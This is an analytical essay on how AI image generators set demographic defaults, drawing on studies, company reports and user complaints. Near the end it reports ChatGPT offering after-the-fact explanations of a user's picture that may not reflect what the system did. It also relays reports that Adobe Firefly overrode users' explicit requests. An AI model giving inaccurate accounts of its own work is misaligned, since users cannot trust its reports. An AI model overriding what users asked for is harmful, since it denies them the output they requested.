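In ice hockey, by contrast, more than 90% of National Hockey League (NHL) players are White, according to Wakerell-Cruz's *NHL goes full woke after internal review finds it's too white*, an article in the conservative outlet The Post Millennial. The article gives no source for this figure, but other reports also suggest that hockey players are mostly White. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I am not very focused on being the first* (2022) counted 27 Black players who had appeared in an NHL game that season. The Professional Women's Hockey League had three Black players in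 2024–25, one fewer than the season before, according to the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder (2024).

Drawing evenly from the seven ethnic groups on the list would misrepresent hockey badly, because six players in seven would be non-White when the real figure is below one in ten. Always choosing the most likely group would also be wrong, because it would leave out the 27 men altogether. If 90% of players were White, a proportional system would draw an all-White team of six about 53% of the time.

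A league's name is much weaker evidence about people who don't play in it. The table gives Bouchet's figures for four roles in the same league and season.

| Role in the WNBA, 2023 | Women | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Players | All | 63.8% |
| Assistant coaches | 68.4% | 55.3% |
| Head coaches | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| League office staff | 74.5% | 25.5% |

A system that assumed WNBA head coaches had the same demographics as the players would usually draw a Black woman, but only three of the 12 head coaches in 2023 were Black women. In the 2026 season there were none, for only the third time in the league's history, according to the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder (2026). Thirteen of the 15 teams have hired a new head coach since the 2023 season, and eight of those jobs went to men, according to CBS Sports' *As WNBA growth continues to skyrocket, Black women head coaches are missing*.

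A system should sometimes draw a Black woman coaching a WNBA team. Noelle Quinn coached Seattle in 2025, and another team could hire a Black woman at any time. With 15 people in the role, one appointment changes a percentage by almost seven points, so a single season's count is a poor estimate of who might plausibly hold the job. Figures pooled over several seasons would be steadier. A user who wants the actual coach of a particular team in 2026 is asking for a named person, and the image should show that person's ethnicity and sex.

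The same caution applies to the men's game. Half of the NBA's head coaches in 2022–23 were Black, compared with seven in ten players. The league has never had a female head coach.

The league is very weak evidence of who is in the crowd. Men buy tickets to women's games, and a team's supporters needn't look like its players. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes people of colour as often feeling isolated in hockey stands, which suggests that the crowds are mostly White too, but it doesn't give the share. Without a count of the crowd, the host city's population is a better starting point than the players.

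### Restaurants

The prompt "diners in a Chinese restaurant" gives the cuisine but not the restaurant's location, which matters more to who is likely to be eating there. In our judgment, not based on counts, the likely diners change as follows when we vary either the cuisine or the location and keep the other the same.

| Setting | Cook | Server | Diners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese restaurant in Chengdu | Almost certainly Chinese | Almost certainly Chinese | Nearly all Chinese |
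| Italian restaurant in Chengdu | Probably Chinese | Probably Chinese | Mostly Chinese |
| Chinese restaurant in Ohio | Often of Chinese descent | Quite possibly of Chinese descent, especially in a family business | Mostly people who live nearby |

A restaurant's location affects who eats there much more than its menu does. An Italian restaurant in Chengdu has much the same diners as a Sichuanese one nearby, but if the Sichuanese restaurant moved to Ohio, its diners would be almost completely different even if the menu stayed the same.

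The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* is of limited help with the staff of a Chinese restaurant, because it doesn't separate cooks by cuisine. The cuisine is still evidence about the cook, since immigrant families founded many of these restaurants and often still run them. But many American kitchens rely on Latino cooks whatever the menu, and the server could be the owner's daughter or a student from a nearby college. A system should often draw the cooks as people of Chinese descent, and the servers less often.

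For the diners, a short calculation shows how little the cuisine tells us. In 2025, about 12.2 million of the 163.5 million employed people in the United States were Asian, or 7.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workers aren't the same as diners, but the figure will do as a rough starting point. Bayes' rule in its odds form is

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × *k*,

where *k* is how many times likelier an Asian American is than anyone else to be eating in the restaurant. The odds before the cue are 0.075/0.925, or about 0.08. If *k* is 5, a figure invented for this example, the odds rise to about 0.41, which is a probability of 29%. Asian diners would become a majority only if *k* were above 12.

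The estimate is lower in Ohio, where Asian people make up about 3% of the population, less than half the national share. The same *k* then gives 13% of diners. "Asian" also covers people of Indian, Filipino and Korean descent, among others, so the share of diners with Chinese ancestry would be smaller. A system that fills the dining room with East Asian faces is inferring the diners' ethnicity from the cuisine.

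In Ohio, the likeliest-value rule would make the opposite mistake and show every diner as White. Drawing each diner separately in proportion would be better but still look odd, since people tend to eat with relatives. A more realistic method would choose a group for each table and then its members. One table might be a Chinese American family and the next a White couple with a Black friend.

Some prompts describe the diners as well as the food. "A Lunar New Year banquet for the Chinese community association in Cleveland" indicates who the banquet is for, so most of the guests should be of Chinese descent.

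### Illnesses

Some illnesses support firmer inferences about who should appear in an image than any restaurant or league does, and image systems have missed them. In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested Adobe Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Generator, Meta's Imagine and Midjourney in February and October 2024. They used the prompt "Photo of the face of a patient with" followed by the name of one of 29 diseases.

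The team planned 80 pictures for each disease from each system. It ended up with 9,060 pictures because Adobe's rules blocked HIV and liver cirrhosis, and Bing stopped producing pictures of substance use disorder after 20. Two people labelled each picture by sex, age, weight and ethnicity, and a third joined them when they disagreed. Agreement was high for sex (kappa 0.963) and ethnicity (0.896).

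Fourteen of the diseases mainly affect people of a particular age, sex or ethnic background. Midjourney got that characteristic right for nine of them, and Adobe for two. Adobe and Meta, and to some extent Midjourney, drew both men and women with prostate cancer, haemophilia B, premenstrual syndrome and eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

Those cues differ in strength. Eclampsia and prostate cancer each occur in only one sex. A transgender patient's appearance may suggest the other sex, but an image of a man with eclampsia is almost always a mistake. Haemophilia B mostly affects men, but a small number of women have it too, so showing a few women among the haemophilia patients would have been accurate.

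These errors did not show in the overall totals. Men were 49% of Adobe's patients and 48% of Meta's, close to the 52% in the real patient data. A system that drew half its prostate cancer patients as women and half its eclampsia patients as men would also show equal numbers of men and women overall, even though half its pictures of each disease would be wrong.

Wiegand and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain few pictures of actual patients, or that the companies' measures against bias may have mixed the sexes where they shouldn't. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The first is more believable for eclampsia than for prostate cancer, whose connection with men is common knowledge and appears often in ordinary text.

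The systems drew too many White patients. White people made up 20% of patients in the pooled real-world data, compared with 28% of those drawn by Meta, 68% by Bing, 78% by Midjourney and 87% by Adobe. The 20% is a worldwide figure, and a German hospital would see a very different mix. But the choice of population cannot explain the whole gap for Bing, Midjourney and Adobe, because the pictures included diseases such as malaria and sickle cell anaemia that mainly affect people of African origin.

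The team scored ethnicity leniently. They added up the differences between each ethnic group's real and pictured shares, and called the result "wrong" only if the total exceeded 100 percentage points. For pyloric stenosis, a stomach condition in infants, 36% of real patients are White, but 79% of the patients in Adobe's images were. The differences added up to 86 points, so Adobe's images counted as "imprecise".

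Fifteen of the diseases carry a stigma, including HIV, tuberculosis and schizophrenia. Wiegand and colleagues found no substantial over-representation of any non-White group in the images for these diseases, whereas nearly all the HIV patients in the 2023 Midjourney experiment were Black. Both results can be right, because the prompts differed (one was for a patient "receiving care", the other for a face) and the model had changed in the meantime.

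If every patient in the slides for a lecture on sickle cell anaemia is Black, students may be slower to suspect the disease in a patient whose family comes from Greece or India, where it also occurs. If the slides show all groups equally, they hide a real difference in risk. Drawing patients in proportion is the best of the three rules here, and a caption can give the figures that a few faces can't show.

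ChatGPT, Gemini and Stable Diffusion were not in the test because their companies' rules prohibited pictures of patients. Wiegand and colleagues propose that such systems should instead ask whether the user wants the picture to reflect the disease's real demographics, or supply the figures with the picture. They also argue that refusing to depict people with stigmatised diseases may reinforce the stigma. A note with the figures seems more useful than a question, since few people who ask for a picture of a patient with prostate cancer would want the patient's demographics chosen at random.

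### Where the inference should stop

These examples suggest five limits on inference from context. None of them holds without exception:

1. The cue must concern the role of the person it is used to describe.
2. The evidence must be about the place and time shown.
3. A likelihood must not become a certainty.
4. The inference must not add status, poverty or crime.
5. Any explicit word must override it.

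The limit on roles would stop a system from extending the players' ethnicity to the coach, or the cook's to the diners. Applied literally, it would also cause mistakes about families, because a cue about one person can affect how a relative should appear even when it has nothing to do with the relative's role. In "a WNBA player celebrating with her parents", the league is unrelated to the parents' jobs, but once the system has drawn a Black player, her parents are much more likely to be Black too. If it picked the parents' ethnicities at random from the general population, a large share of Black players would have two White parents, which happens through adoption but much less often.

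The same cue can mean different things in different places and times. A malaria patient in Ghana is very likely to be Black, one in India is very likely to be Indian, and one in a Munich hospital may be a German tourist back from either country. Figures can also go out of date quickly, as the example of WNBA coaches shows. Local evidence therefore matters for differences that depend on society or geography, and a system without it should allow a wider range of people rather than borrow a precise percentage from another country. Other inferences don't need local evidence. A picture of a patient with eclampsia in fourteenth-century Norway should show a woman, even though there are no case counts from that time and place.

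The HIV pictures from 2023 turned a likelihood into a certainty. Roughly two-thirds of people with HIV live in sub-Saharan Africa, so a worldwide sample of patients should contain many Black people, but not 99%. Always drawing the most likely person is correct only when the user asks for that person, as with "the most typical American nurse" but not "a nurse". According to Nursa, an American nurse picked at random would most probably be a White woman of about 50, so drawing her every time is a correct answer to the first prompt, and drawing a man in his twenties is a wrong one.

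Crime needs a stricter limit because viewers can easily mistake the share of offenders who belong to a group for the share of the group who offend. Suppose that 1% of a town's residents shoplift, and that a group making up 20% of the town accounts for 40% of the shoplifters. A proportional system would show members of the group in 40% of its pictures of shoplifters, matching P(group | shoplifter). Viewers may use those pictures to judge P(shoplifter | group), which is 0.4 × 0.01/0.2, or 2%. The pictures don't show the other 98% of the group, who don't shoplift. For "a shoplifter" in a leaflet for shopkeepers, the system should follow the makeup of the town's general population and ignore the crime figures.

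A milder version of the problem arises when the jobs differ in rank. Nursa cites a study of 4,397 American hospitals in which women held 91% of chief nursing officer posts but only 27% of chief executive posts. If a system always makes the nurse a woman and the hospital's chief executive a man, every picture of the two together shows a man in charge of a woman. Over many pictures, some chief executives should be women and some nurses should be men.

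Image generators can add signs of suffering as well as signs of status. Three of the four generators that Wiegand and colleagues tested showed White patients with stigmatised diseases as sad, anxious or in pain more often than other patients, although the prompt did not specify an expression.

A complete ban on showing poverty would go too far. The prompt "A family in a Dust Bowl migrant camp in 1936" describes poor people, and a picture of them in new clothes beside a new car would be false. But the system shouldn't infer poverty from a person's ethnicity, for example by showing a hut when asked for an African family.

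When a user specifies a person's sex or ethnicity, the image should match it, whatever the statistics. "A male nurse" means a man even in Georgia, and "a Black hockey player" means a Black player even though the NHL has few. But if prompt rewriting adds "her" to a nurse prompt, the image model receives an explicit word that the user never chose. Treating that word as a request would let the language model's guess override every other limit. The system therefore has to track which words came from the user, and only those should count as explicit.

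## How defaults are set, and for which population

The prompt "a happy person" includes no job, place, period or illness, so it gives no cue about who should appear. The system still has to draw someone, and the people it draws across many images make up a population. A developer could aim for any of five populations.

| Standard | Whom it serves | Whom it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | People who resemble those in the pictures the developer collected | Everyone whom those pictures show rarely |
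| The world | Publishers with a worldwide audience | A village school that wants pictures of people who might live there |
| The user's country | Publishers with a local audience | Small minorities, and users who work for clients abroad |
| An even mix of groups | Small groups, and users who want variety | Large groups, and anyone whom the list of groups leaves out |
| People like the user | Users who want pictures of their own lives | Users who make pictures for other people |

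The choice of standard hardly matters for sex, because about half the people shown would be women whether images matched the world population, that of nearly any country or an even mix. The standards give different results for ethnicity because each is based on a different audience, and the prompt doesn't specify one.

If a developer does nothing, the training data sets a model's defaults. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) prompted eight downloadable models for a photorealistic portrait of a person, collected 1,000 faces from each, and used software to label the faces.

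| Model | Developers | Women | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Schnell | Western | 36.0% | 8.8% |
| Proteus | Western | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Western | 17.2% | 13.9% |
| SANA 1.5 | Western | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | Chinese | 82.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-Image | Chinese | 12.7% | 20.1% |
| Kolors | Chinese | 46.2% | 0.3% |
| Wan2.1 | Chinese | 47.2% | 20.0% |
| World population | | 49.7% | 16.9% |

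Only two of the eight models produced close to half women. Some of the others produced too many women and some too few, though half is the right share under almost every standard. No one could therefore announce "whatever the training data contains" as a standard in advance.

Emotion words in the prompt also changed the ethnicity and age of the people shown, though they specify neither. Of the six emotions that Wei and colleagues tested, "happy" had the smallest effect. "Disgusted" raised the average share of White faces from 49.0% to 81.4% and cut the share of Asian faces from 26.3% to 2.1%. "Angry" halved the share of people in their twenties and thirties. A developer who checks only a neutral prompt will miss these changes.

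The world standard is hard to calculate because no global census records ethnicity. Wei and colleagues assigned most countries to a single group, used census figures for mixed countries such as the United States, and put the White share at about 11%. At that rate, 63% of sets of four images would contain no White person (0.89⁴). That might suit an international charity but would not suit a parish newsletter in rural Norway.

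### OpenAI's changing target

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, from 2022, announced a technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that specify neither race nor gender. It was meant to make images reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. OpenAI did not publish how the technique worked. Users soon asked for a person holding a sign, without saying what the sign should say, and reported signs with words such as "black" or "female" on them, probably because the system was adding those words to the prompt.

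OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. That figure would fit a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The test also measured whether users noticed variety, not whether the pictures matched the world's population.

In 2023, OpenAI used ChatGPT to rewrite prompts for DALL·E 3. An early trial had produced people who were mostly White, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe more varied people when the user hadn't specified them. This raised the score on an internal test from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewriting step, by a separate language model, raised it to 77.1. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. OpenAI launched without the second step, which accounted for about four-fifths of the total improvement, because of trade-offs between speed, performance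 and user experience.

The rewriting also sometimes went too far, which OpenAI called "over-grounding". It changed details in the user's text, added people to scenes where the user had not asked for any, and gave human characteristics to non-human things. OpenAI also conceded that the resulting mix might not match the population of any culture or region, which was a retreat from its 2022 goal.

OpenAI took a third approach with 4o image generation, the image model it added to ChatGPT in March 2025. The company said it would invest in *post-training*, a further round of training on selected examples after the main one, and would include more diverse examples in it. It didn't say how much post-training had contributed to the model's improvement so far. Defaults set this way are harder to inspect than those set by rewriting prompts, because a company can show users a rewritten prompt but has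 no equivalent text to show for a default inside the model.

### What the 2025 figures measure

OpenAI compared the two models on prompts that left ethnicity and sex open, with 20 tries for each prompt.

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| White people, prompts for individuals | 90% | 67% |
| White people, prompts for groups | 81% | 64% |
| Men, prompts for individuals | 86% | 79% |
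| Men, prompts for groups | 61% | 56% |
| Prompts for individuals that gave more than one ethnicity | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy for ethnicity, prompts for individuals | 0.13 | 0.36 |

DALL·E 3 drew 86% men in a later test that used a fixed list of prompts, including jobs such as "a doctor". The pictures in its early trial had mostly shown women, but people in that trial chose what to request, and some may have asked for women. Neither result is the model's default for people in general.

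The jump from 52% to 85% is less impressive than it looks, because a prompt counts as varied if even one of its 20 pictures differs from the rest. If 19 show White people and one shows a Black person, a user who sees four of the 20 has a 20% chance of seeing any variety.

Shannon entropy also takes account of how even the mix is. OpenAI sorted people into seven ethnic groups, and a scale that ends at 1 for an even mix implies the formula

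*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log 7,

where *pᵢ* is the share of pictures showing group *i*. Nineteen White people and one Black person give a score of 0.10. Ten of each give 0.36, and only an even spread over all seven groups gives 1. The average prompt for an individual therefore went from slightly more varied than nineteen to one, to about as varied as an even split between two groups.

Most of the new variety came from Black people, whose share among individuals rose from 0% to 19%, while the share of East Asians fell from 7% to 2%. Indians made up 2% and Southeast Asians 0%. These shares don't match the world population, which is nearly one-fifth Indian. They also differ from the US population, which is about one-fifth Latino, compared with only 5% of the people drawn.

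OpenAI said its figures didn't imply a single correct balance, but that it eventually wanted to make the results for open prompts "more localized to any one user's particular location". Over three years, its stated target had changed from the world's population to a mix that might not match any place's population, and then to the population of the user's location.

It is hard to tell from OpenAI's later publications whether the company has made progress towards that goal. The April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports how often the safety checks caught forbidden pictures and how the company handled biological risks, but it contains no demographic evaluation. OpenAI also added a mode that can generate several pictures from one prompt, which could in principle let the system plan the mix of people across a set.

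Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) describes a small outside test from the same month. The tester opened a new account, turned off memory and personalisation, and asked for one picture of a person in each of 11 jobs. Nine of the people looked White and seven were men. When the tester repeated the prompts with an instruction to avoid stereotypes, nearly all the pictures showed women, and nine of the 11 had the same short dark hairstyle. The article says that all 11 were women, but also that the line cook was still an Asian man. The instruction seems to have replaced one default with another, because if it had made each sex equally likely, at least ten women in 11 pictures would occur less than 1% of the time. One picture per job is too few to judge any single job.

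### A new instruction for each prompt

In a larger study from December 2025, Park and colleagues found the same weakness in fixed instructions. They compared four image models that use a language model to interpret the prompt with four that use simpler text encoders. The first group followed prompts more closely but drew a narrower range of people. The two groups also differ in other ways, such as their training data, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the language model is responsible.

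Specifying one attribute also reduced variation in the others. When the prompt asked for a female civil engineer, the models often drew a White woman with blonde hair. Overriding the default for sex may therefore strengthen the default for ethnicity.

The remedy that Park and colleagues propose, FairPro, replaces the developer's standing instruction with a new one for each prompt:

1. The system's own language model reads the user's prompt.
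2. It lists the stereotyped ways in which an image model might fill the gaps.
3. It writes an instruction that keeps every attribute the user stated and varies the rest.
4. The image model draws the picture under that instruction.

For "a female data engineer", the instruction should keep the engineer female and vary her age and ethnicity. The table shows the average skew for plain job titles, where 0 is an even mix.

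| Method | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's standing instruction | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed fairness instruction made both models slightly worse. Rewriting the user's prompt barely helped, perhaps because the new wording was often vague. For example, "a doctor" became "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which varies the settings but leaves the model to draw its default doctor. FairPro did better and added only about 5% to the running time of Qwen-Image and 23% to that of SANA. On SANA, however, it made images generated from plain job titles match their prompts slightly less well.

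FairPro still left both models much closer to drawing a single group than to an even mix. An even mix is also a debatable target, because with the study's seven ethnic categories, one in seven happy people would be drawn as White whether the user was in Lagos or Oslo. Park and colleagues accept that the right distribution depends on context and call it an open question. A developer could use their method equally well for another standard by telling the language model to vary people according to a country's population.

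### Chinese models that draw White people

Wei and colleagues' results suggest that local defaults do not arise by themselves when companies in more countries build image models. Most of the Chinese models they tested drew too many White faces and too few Asian ones, even compared with the population of China. The averages for the four Chinese models and the four Western ones were very similar, and models within each group differed far more than the groups did.

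Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT was the exception, with about 90% Asian faces, close to the Han Chinese share of China's population (91%). A developer can therefore build a model with a local default. But 82% of the people Hunyuan drew were women and almost none were Black, so its default would suit few users other than Chinese users who wanted Chinese faces.

Writing prompts in Chinese didn't produce more Chinese people either. In Hunyuan, Qwen-Image and Wan2.1, the share of White faces went up when the team switched from English to Chinese prompts. Kolors drew women 46% of the time in English but 0.3% of the time in Chinese, although the Chinese prompt didn't indicate sex. A test only in English would have given Kolors one of the best scores for balance between the sexes, even though its Chinese users would have seen almost only men.

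Western models looked less biased when Wei and colleagues compared them with the populations of the United States and Europe instead of the world. The bias an audit finds therefore depends partly on the reference population. The Chinese models overrepresented White faces by either comparison. This probably reflects the pictures available for training, though nobody has publicly audited those models' data in comparable depth.

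### Adobe Firefly and the user's location

Adobe built the localised default that OpenAI named as a goal. Marketplace's *Solutions to AI image bias raise their own ethical questions* (2023) reports that Firefly, Adobe's image generator, assigned skin tones at random to the people it drew, based on an estimate of the range in the user's country. Alexandru Costin, an Adobe vice president, said the purpose was to "represent fairly the population".

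This rule uses the makeup of the whole country instead of the makeup of the profession. About 14% of Americans are Black but only 6% of American doctors are, according to Marketplace. A set of four American doctors would include at least one Black doctor about 45% of the time if it followed the country's makeup, compared with 22% if it followed the profession's. Rumman Chowdhury, a researcher on responsible AI, told Marketplace that pictures should generally reflect the world we want to see. Chowdhury gave the example of a job advertisement for a bartender that shows only White men and so discourages other people from applying. The dispute does not arise for "a happy person" because the prompt names no profession.

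Adobe's own publications give less detail about the method. *Building with everyone is just building better* describes an analysis of more than 200,000 images and prompts, followed by changes to the training data, and doesn't mention location. The clearest recent statement is from the company's support forum, where an Adobe employee wrote in August 2025 that Firefly uses "your geolocation to show people with similar ethnicities to your region". For someone on a virtual private network (VPN), it uses the network's location.

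The employee was replying to *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen* (itsf999, 2025), a complaint in German that pictures of several people mostly showed people of colour. The user, who is White and lives in Europe, said that 99% of the clients for the graphics were also White. If the defaults had followed location, the pictures should have shown mostly White people. The user denied having a VPN problem, and another European on the forum did not see the pattern. One report is not enough to tell whether the location step failed, some other rule intervened or the user had a run of unusual pictures.

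Other complaints describe a default that is local, but wrongly so. Each of these is one person's account:

- In Turkey, a user got people who looked to them as if they came from the United Arab Emirates, even after asking for Europeans.
- In Singapore, the poster of *Bias in human images prompt* (2024), whose account carried an Adobe Employee label, got local faces and found no way to choose a multi-ethnic group.
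- In Switzerland, a user who wanted stand-up comedians got people dressed as cowherds.
- In Japan, a user got people in historical dress and pointed out that nobody wears a kimono in daily life.
- In Ireland, CJWex (2024), in *Images including people are severely culturally out of touch*, asked for a person who couldn't sleep and got something like a leprechaun.

The Turkish, Swiss and Japanese accounts all appear in a thread on regional bias started by the user gino349578368ax4 (2024). People who like their pictures rarely write to a support forum, so these posts can't show how often Firefly produces the wrong result, but they suggest that the problem had more than one cause. The Singaporean complaint seems odd, since Singapore is multi-ethnic and an accurate local default would often show a mixed group.

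Prompt rewriting is a likely explanation for the costumes. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, used DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate pictures of people of 206 nationalities in five everyday activities. Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4% of the 2,060 pictures, sometimes where it would have hindered the activity. One model's rewriting step had added "traditional" to 50.3% of the prompts that produced such clothing and 16.6% of those that didn't. If a location step adds a country's name to the prompt, it could easily have the same effect. A developer could avoid this by having the step specify only the people's likely appearance, not their clothes or the scenery.

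Several users also reported that their location overrode their prompts. One in Guatemala said they got the same kind of person whatever ethnicity they named, and one in Japan said they asked for a White couple and got an Asian couple in kimonos. In a complaint from Canada, *Your Firefly AI image generator is only generating images of Asian people*, defaultgkxdz8mmrrmz (2026) reports getting Asian people even after asking for none. If these accounts are accurate, the generator overrides explicit requests, which is worse than a badly chosen default.

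A user's location gives some indication of what they want, for example when they need a picture for a leaflet about a local clinic, and using it is better than giving everyone the mix that suits Americans. But the picture may be meant for another country. In the thread on regional bias, a user who seems to be in Peru explained that the work was often for other markets. Matching a country's population also serves its minorities poorly. If images did so in a country where 2% of people are Black, a Black user who asked for "a happy person" would have to generate 50 pictures, on average, to get one that looked like them. Location should therefore make some people more likely to appear without ruling anybody out, and it should give way to any word in the prompt and to anything the user has said about the audience.

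### Guessing from a name, a language or a memory

A system could base its guess on the individual user instead of the user's country. It would have to infer what the user looks like, and then whether the user wants images of people who look similar. For a Korean designer working on a campaign in Brazil, the system could get the first inference right and the second wrong.

*NAMESAKES* (2026) tests image models on more than a thousand names of public figures, each paired with an altered name that looks similar on the page. Models often reproduce the faces of celebrities. When they don't recognise a name, they often invent a plausible face based on the ethnicity or sex the name suggests. A user who writes "Miguel" in a prompt probably does want the picture to suit the name. But the study tested names in prompts, so it doesn't show that systems use the name on a user's account in the same way.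 A developer who tried this would often be wrong, since people acquire names through marriage, adoption and colonial history as well as ancestry.

Language is a poor guide for a similar reason, since a prompt in Spanish could come from Madrid, Lima or Los Angeles. The image generator may also not receive the prompt in its original language. Urman and colleagues found that Imagen 4 and DALL·E 3 returned every rewritten prompt in English, whatever the original language, while GPT Image 1.5 translated some prompts and left others as they were.

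Stored memory contains much more about a user, but the available evidence suggests that systems don't use it well. The writer Kieran Snyder asked ChatGPT to draw a picture of Snyder at work using all the information it had. It drew a Black woman, although Snyder is White. Snyder then collected pictures from others who had tried the same prompt for *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work*.

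| | In the pictures | Among the people who sent them |
|---|---|---|
| Black women, nearly all in their thirties | 43% | About 5% |
| East or South Asian people | About 1% | About 20% (all Asian people) |

The sample is far from random, because Snyder had published the first picture before asking for others, and people who got a similar one had more reason to reply. That could inflate the 43%. This bias is less likely to explain the near absence of Asian faces, because Asian users did reply, and almost all of them got a picture of someone who was not Asian.

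ChatGPT explained Snyder's picture by citing an interest in character development and "cultural fluency around bias". It told other people that white skin or a male figure was a neutral choice. These explanations are weak evidence of how the system works, since a language model can produce a plausible reason after the fact. But if they are roughly right, the system was inferring ethnicity from interests and jobs and presenting the result as personalized. Some users had already given ChatGPT photographs of themselves, which it did not use.

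Google's *New ways to create personalized images in the Gemini app*, from April 2026, describes an optional feature that draws on a user's connected Google apps. For a picture of "me and my family", it can use labelled photographs from the user's library, which is more reliable than guessing what people look like. A Sources button shows which photograph it used. Google first offered the feature to paying subscribers in the United States. On 29 June, Sharon (2026) announced in *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users* that eligible American users could have it free.

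Google's announcement concerns pictures of the user's own life and tastes. Extending the feature to pictures of strangers would be a mistake. A user whose photo library is full of Korean relatives hasn't asked for every happy person in a generated picture to be Korean, and might find the assumption intrusive. If the user writes in the settings that pictures should show Korean people unless a prompt says otherwise, the system can follow that instruction instead of guessing from the photos.

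### What the user can see and change

Whichever standard a company picks will be wrong for some users, so it matters how easily they can discover the choice and change it.

| Method | What the user sees | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden rewriting | Only the picture | Reword the prompt and hope |
| Visible rewritten prompt | The words that the system added | Delete or replace them |
| Varied set of four | Several possible people | Pick one |
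| Settings menu | The standard in force | Choose another for all later prompts |

When an image generator rewrites prompts without telling users, those who like the result have the least to do, while the others have to guess why they got it. For *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, Albergotti (2024) asked Firefly for a comic-book character who was an old White man. One of the four pictures matched the request, and the others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a White woman. An Adobe customer had made a similar complaint the year before. Neither of them saw any explanation on the screen for why Firefly had disregarded the prompt.

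Seeing the rewritten prompt would have given users something to correct, provided they could read it. Someone who writes in Thai gains little from a paragraph of English. If the rewritten prompt still contains only "a happy person", the image model determines who appears, and the text has nothing about that choice for the user to see or delete.

A varied set of four avoids both problems, because the user can judge the pictures without knowing how the system made them. It suits "a happy person" particularly well, because the system only has to include somebody the user can use, not find the one right person. But the set has to vary in more than one way. A user complained in *DEI and Woke crap* (2025) that Firefly gave the same mix for a country singer, a fairy and a rock star, always two Black men, a White woman and an Asian person. The user said the mix changed only with a request for "a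 terrible person", which produced four White men. This is one angry post, and it may exaggerate. A fixed quota could explain the repeated mix, though not the four White men. Under such a quota, a user could request any number of sets for a country singer and never get a White man. Drawing a new mix each time would prevent this.

Firefly users have asked for the fourth method. One suggested an optional country selector, and another wanted to choose between American, African and Japanese settings. A menu with entries such as "my region", "worldwide" and "as varied as possible" would let a designer in Lima specify once that the client is in Madrid. The choice should apply to a project rather than an account, because the next client may be somewhere else. Most people never open a settings menu, so the company still has to choose a default for them.

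The varied set is the best default for someone using an image app directly, with a visible setting for those who want something narrower. The company can give extra weight to the user's region when it picks the four people, as long as it also includes others and keeps the clothes ordinary.

Many AI-generated images reach people through other companies' products, which may show only one image instead of a set to choose from. The Mind the Product test began with such a tool, a prototype that turned a small business's vacancy into a finished advertisement with one picture. It repeatedly drew window cleaners as young White men, but a business owner would have seen a single plausible image and no sign of a pattern. The tool's developer has to choose the standard, since neither the owner nor the image company can see all the advertisements together. The developer could track who appears in advertisements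 across customers and send the image model explicit prompts that vary the window cleaner, or let the owner choose on the form where they enter the company's name and brand colour.
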